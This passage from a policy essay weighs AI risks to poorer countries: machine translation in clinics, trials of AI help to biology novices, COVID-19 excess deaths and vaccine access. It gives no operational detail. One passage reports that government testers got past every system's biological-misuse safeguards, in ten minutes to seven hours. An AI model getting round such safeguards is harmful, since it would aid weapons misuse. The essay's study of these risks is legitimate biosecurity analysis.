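The balance of benefit and harm depends on the care patients would get without the tool. In a hospital where a senior doctor reviews every case, the same tool might prevent few errors, so its unsafe alerts would matter more. If a clinic used it to replace the officer, Penda's results would no longer apply, because an officer examined every patient and typed the notes that the model read. Agweyu and colleagues expect that poorer clinics might benefit more than Penda's because they have more mistakes to prevent. That is plausible, but many of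 those clinics have no electronic records and nobody to coach the staff, so they would also find it harder to make the tool work.

Without Google Translate, a patient may have a professional interpreter, a relative who speaks some English, or nothing. Google Translate is clearly worse than the interpreter. It may be better than nothing for a message such as "come back on Tuesday", but worse than nothing for a prescription. A patient who can't read her English instructions knows she doesn't understand them and may find someone to ask, but she has no reason to ask if a fluent Tigrinya translation tells her to walk on a broken leg.

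Clinics can reduce that danger cheaply by limiting what they translate by machine. For the instructions they give most often, such as how to take a common antibiotic, they could use sentences that a person has translated and checked once. This would not help with unusual conversations, but clinics would no longer rely on Google Translate for the drug names and doses that it lost or changed.

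## Biological misuse and the burden of a pandemic

An infectious disease can kill people on every continent, wherever the first case was, whereas a mistranslated prescription hurts the patient who reads it. Companies weigh biological misuse so heavily in their frameworks because it is one of the few ways a small group could cause the thousands of deaths in their thresholds. Such a group would most likely work somewhere with good laboratories, which few of the poorest countries have. If COVID-19 is a guide, most of the deaths would be in middle-income countries.

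No publicly known outbreak has resulted from AI-assisted misuse, so the evidence on AI's contribution comes from experiments.

### What information cannot replace

Causing an outbreak on purpose takes a laboratory, specialised supplies and practical skill as well as information. A chatbot can provide the information. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and watching others do it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that these barriers have kept misuse rare by limiting how many people could attempt it, and that AI is now eroding them.

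Money and scientific training do not guarantee that a group can carry out a deadly biological attack. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, as well as its own laboratories, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It did kill people with a chemical weapon.

How much AI helps probably depends on who is using it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment and so make more use of the same advice. Laboratory insiders already have access, so a chatbot's refusals are less effective against them.

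Some specialists think people rely too much on the skill barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy because some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest controlled test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

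The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human guidance. The tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The AI group used the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous biology requests switched off. The group mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, because GPT-5 arrived only in the last two weeks.

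Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

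The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading for mid-2025 models. One of the two funders named in the paper was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which advised on the design but did not control it.

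The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### The gap between the screen and the bench

AI helps beginners far more with tasks on a screen. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models alone often did better still, so the beginners were not using them as well as they could have.

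In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan as those in the internet group. That does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 67% of the AI group would have, a little over twice the share. The institute also reports that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, but it gives no figures for this.

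Many people had expected more from the trial because of AI models' test scores. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the participants used, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a multiple-choice score measures what a model knows when an expert words the question, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

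Some of the wrong answers came from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people appeared to have picked the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that poor hands-on skill was the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

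The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since people who worked out the right materials may also have been better with their hands. But a computer could have completely solved the problem of choosing the materials, and the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial to find a larger effect. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

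### What has changed since mid-2025

The models in the trial were already being replaced when its results came out in February 2026. The United Nations panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments need evidence to act but it may arrive too late to be useful.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged, with some uncertainty, that the model underlying both could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic sells the Fable version with safeguards against such requests and gives the more permissive Mythos version only to vetted users. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's latest model highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more so than its predecessors.

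Newer human studies are less informative about laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned 527 teams playing attackers to three groups, and 67 specialists judged their work blind. Overall, AI's help was below the study's threshold for concern, and biology was the least worrying of the four weapon types. The study tested planning and knowledge, so it cannot replace a laboratory trial.

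In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection described a trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan with either its own Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the trial was very small, and comparing two AI models is weak evidence of how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. Until someone publishes one, the best evidence from a real laboratory remains a trial of models that are now more than a year old.

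Even a large effect in the laboratory might raise the overall danger by less. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expect other obstacles to stop many of the people AI helps. Their estimate is informed opinion, and the same project's predicted completion rates for the 2025 trial, 12% without AI and 27% with it, were both far too high.

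### Starting from a country with few laboratories

Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, so their completion rates don't reflect the difficulty of getting into one, which would be the biggest obstacle in a low-infrastructure state. Suppose that 1,000 beginners in each of two countries wanted to finish the trial's core tasks, and that 100 of them could get into a suitable laboratory in the first country but only two in the second. At the trial's rate without AI, about 6.6 people would finish in the first country and 0.13 in the second. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, it would add 2.6 finishers in the first and 0.05 in the second, a roughly 50-fold difference due entirely to laboratory access. The access figures are invented, and finishing the tasks falls far short of making a weapon.

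A country that is poorly equipped on average can still have advanced laboratories. Several African countries have ones that study infectious diseases, and an insider there would have much the same access as an insider in Europe. Organised groups can also import what they can't get locally, as the scam gangs on Myanmar's border did with satellite internet.

People who live in low-infrastructure states can also study and work abroad, and they can order supplies and laboratory services from foreign companies. Customer checks by those companies can therefore protect other countries as well as their own.

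Automated laboratories may further weaken the link between skill and place. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. The person making the request doesn't need bench skills and in principle could be anywhere. But people built and stocked the laboratory, stepped in when equipment failed, and interpreted some of the results. Turner notes that the study does not show that a beginner could do dangerous work with the system. A government that oversees such a laboratory would be better placed to stop misuse than the government of the customer's country.

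### Where COVID-19 killed people

COVID-19 is the best-measured precedent for the harm a pandemic does in rich and poor countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number normally expected, which include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* reports WHO's central estimate of 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million.

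The shares below come from *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, published by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The rates are approximate because they use rounded populations.

| Countries' income group | Share of excess deaths | Excess deaths | Population | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 2.2m | 1.2bn | 190 |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 4.2m | 2.5bn | 170 |
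| Lower-middle | 53% | 7.9m | 3.3bn | 240 |
| Low | 4% | 0.6m | 0.7bn | 90 |

Middle-income countries had 81% of the deaths. Together, all countries outside the high-income group had 85%, about the same as their share of the world's population. The poorest countries had by far the lowest death rate, less than half that of the richest.

Age explains much of the low rate in the poorest countries. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and only about 3% of people in low-income countries are 65 or older, compared with about 19% in high-income ones. Suppose the disease kills 5% of infected people in that age group and 0.1% of everyone younger. If everyone caught it and received the same care, it would kill about 1% of people in a typical high-income country and 0.25% in a typical low-income one. Based on age alone, the poorest countries should have had about a quarter of the rich countries'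 death rate, but WHO estimates that they had nearly half. Either more people there caught the disease, or those who did were more likely to die at a given age, as one would expect where hospitals lack oxygen and staff.

This protection came from the age pattern of one disease. Many other infections kill mostly small children, and a pandemic that did so would hit the countries with the youngest populations hardest.

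Missing records make the low-income figure uncertain. Governments reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for the two years, about a third of WHO's estimate. According to The BMJ, a WHO official blamed the undercount on a lack of testing and death certification. Seventy countries do not produce cause-of-death certificates, and six in ten deaths went unreported even before the pandemic. Where there were no usable records, WHO estimated deaths with a statistical model, so the 4% is closer to a prediction than a count. If the true number of deaths in low-income countries was twice as high, their share would be about 8%, still slightly below their 9% share of the world's population.

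The largest dispute concerns India, a lower-middle-income country. WHO estimated about 4.7 million excess deaths there, almost ten times the official COVID-19 toll of roughly 480,000. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that India's health ministry accused WHO of publishing without "adequately addressing India's concerns". If India's own figure replaced WHO's estimate, middle-income countries would still account for about 73% of world deaths, down from 81%.

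### Who got vaccines, and when

At the start of July 2021, about 1% of people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about half of people in high-income countries, according to Our World in Data. By the end of the year, the shares were below 10% in low-income countries and around three-quarters in high-income countries.

The delay mattered more than it appears from the totals. Low-income countries had roughly 21 million people aged 65 or over, but the 1% of their population who had received a dose by then was about seven million people. Even if every early dose had gone to someone in that age group, two-thirds of the group would have had none. Two doses for all 21 million would have taken 42 million doses, under 2% of the more than three billion already given worldwide.

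The shortage had several causes. Rich countries had signed contracts early and were vaccinating healthy young adults while old people elsewhere waited. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and India largely stopped exports in spring 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. Later in the year, as supplies improved, some health services lacked the refrigerators and staff to use the doses quickly.

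An AI-assisted pandemic could follow the same pattern. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it would not determine which country received the first batches.

### Preventing misuse or preparing for outbreaks

AI companies rely on the argument that stopping an outbreak at its source protects every country. Jia and colleagues' doubts about the skill barrier to biological misuse support this argument, because safeguards matter more if that barrier is weaker.

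Safeguards are improving, but they don't stop everyone. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around them in every system it tested. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to eight months behind the best closed models when the institute compared them. It therefore argues that safeguards on the strongest models mainly delay misuse, and that governments should use the delay to strengthen society's defences.

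Some countries can use that time better than others. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public money and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). That is about £4 per person. The same spending per person in Malawi would equal around 1% of annual national output. Some of the lab's discoveries may help other countries, but its stated purpose is to strengthen the United Kingdom.

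WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded to the estimates by urging all countries to invest in stronger health systems and better health information. Devex quoted a speaker who warned that undercounting deaths may lead to under-investing and to missing the places with the greatest need. Neither was talking about AI. Segun and colleagues were, but they don't say how large a share of biosecurity money poorer countries should get.

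A rough calculation can test the two claims, using the earlier invented figures of a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 20 million people. Halving that chance would save an expected 10,000 lives a year. If natural pandemics just as deadly had a one-in-fifty chance each year, and better preparedness in poorer countries cut the deaths in any pandemic by a tenth, preparedness would save an expected 42,000 lives a year, 40,000 of them from natural pandemics. Halving the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic would save more lives than preparedness only if that chance were above one in 200 a year.

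The calculation supports spending more on preparedness, mostly because of diseases unrelated to AI. It gives AI companies no reason to relax their safeguards, but it weakens the claim that preventing misuse at its source is enough, because a natural outbreak would require the same clinics, laboratories and vaccine deliveries.

COVID-19 also suggests where the money should go. Aid aimed only at the poorest countries would have missed most of the people who died. Devex lists 20 countries that together had over 80% of the excess deaths, and none was low-income. Lower-middle-income countries had the highest death rate and more than half of all deaths. For the poorest countries, recording deaths would be a cheap place to start, because a health ministry that does not know how many people usually die in a district will be slow to notice an increase.
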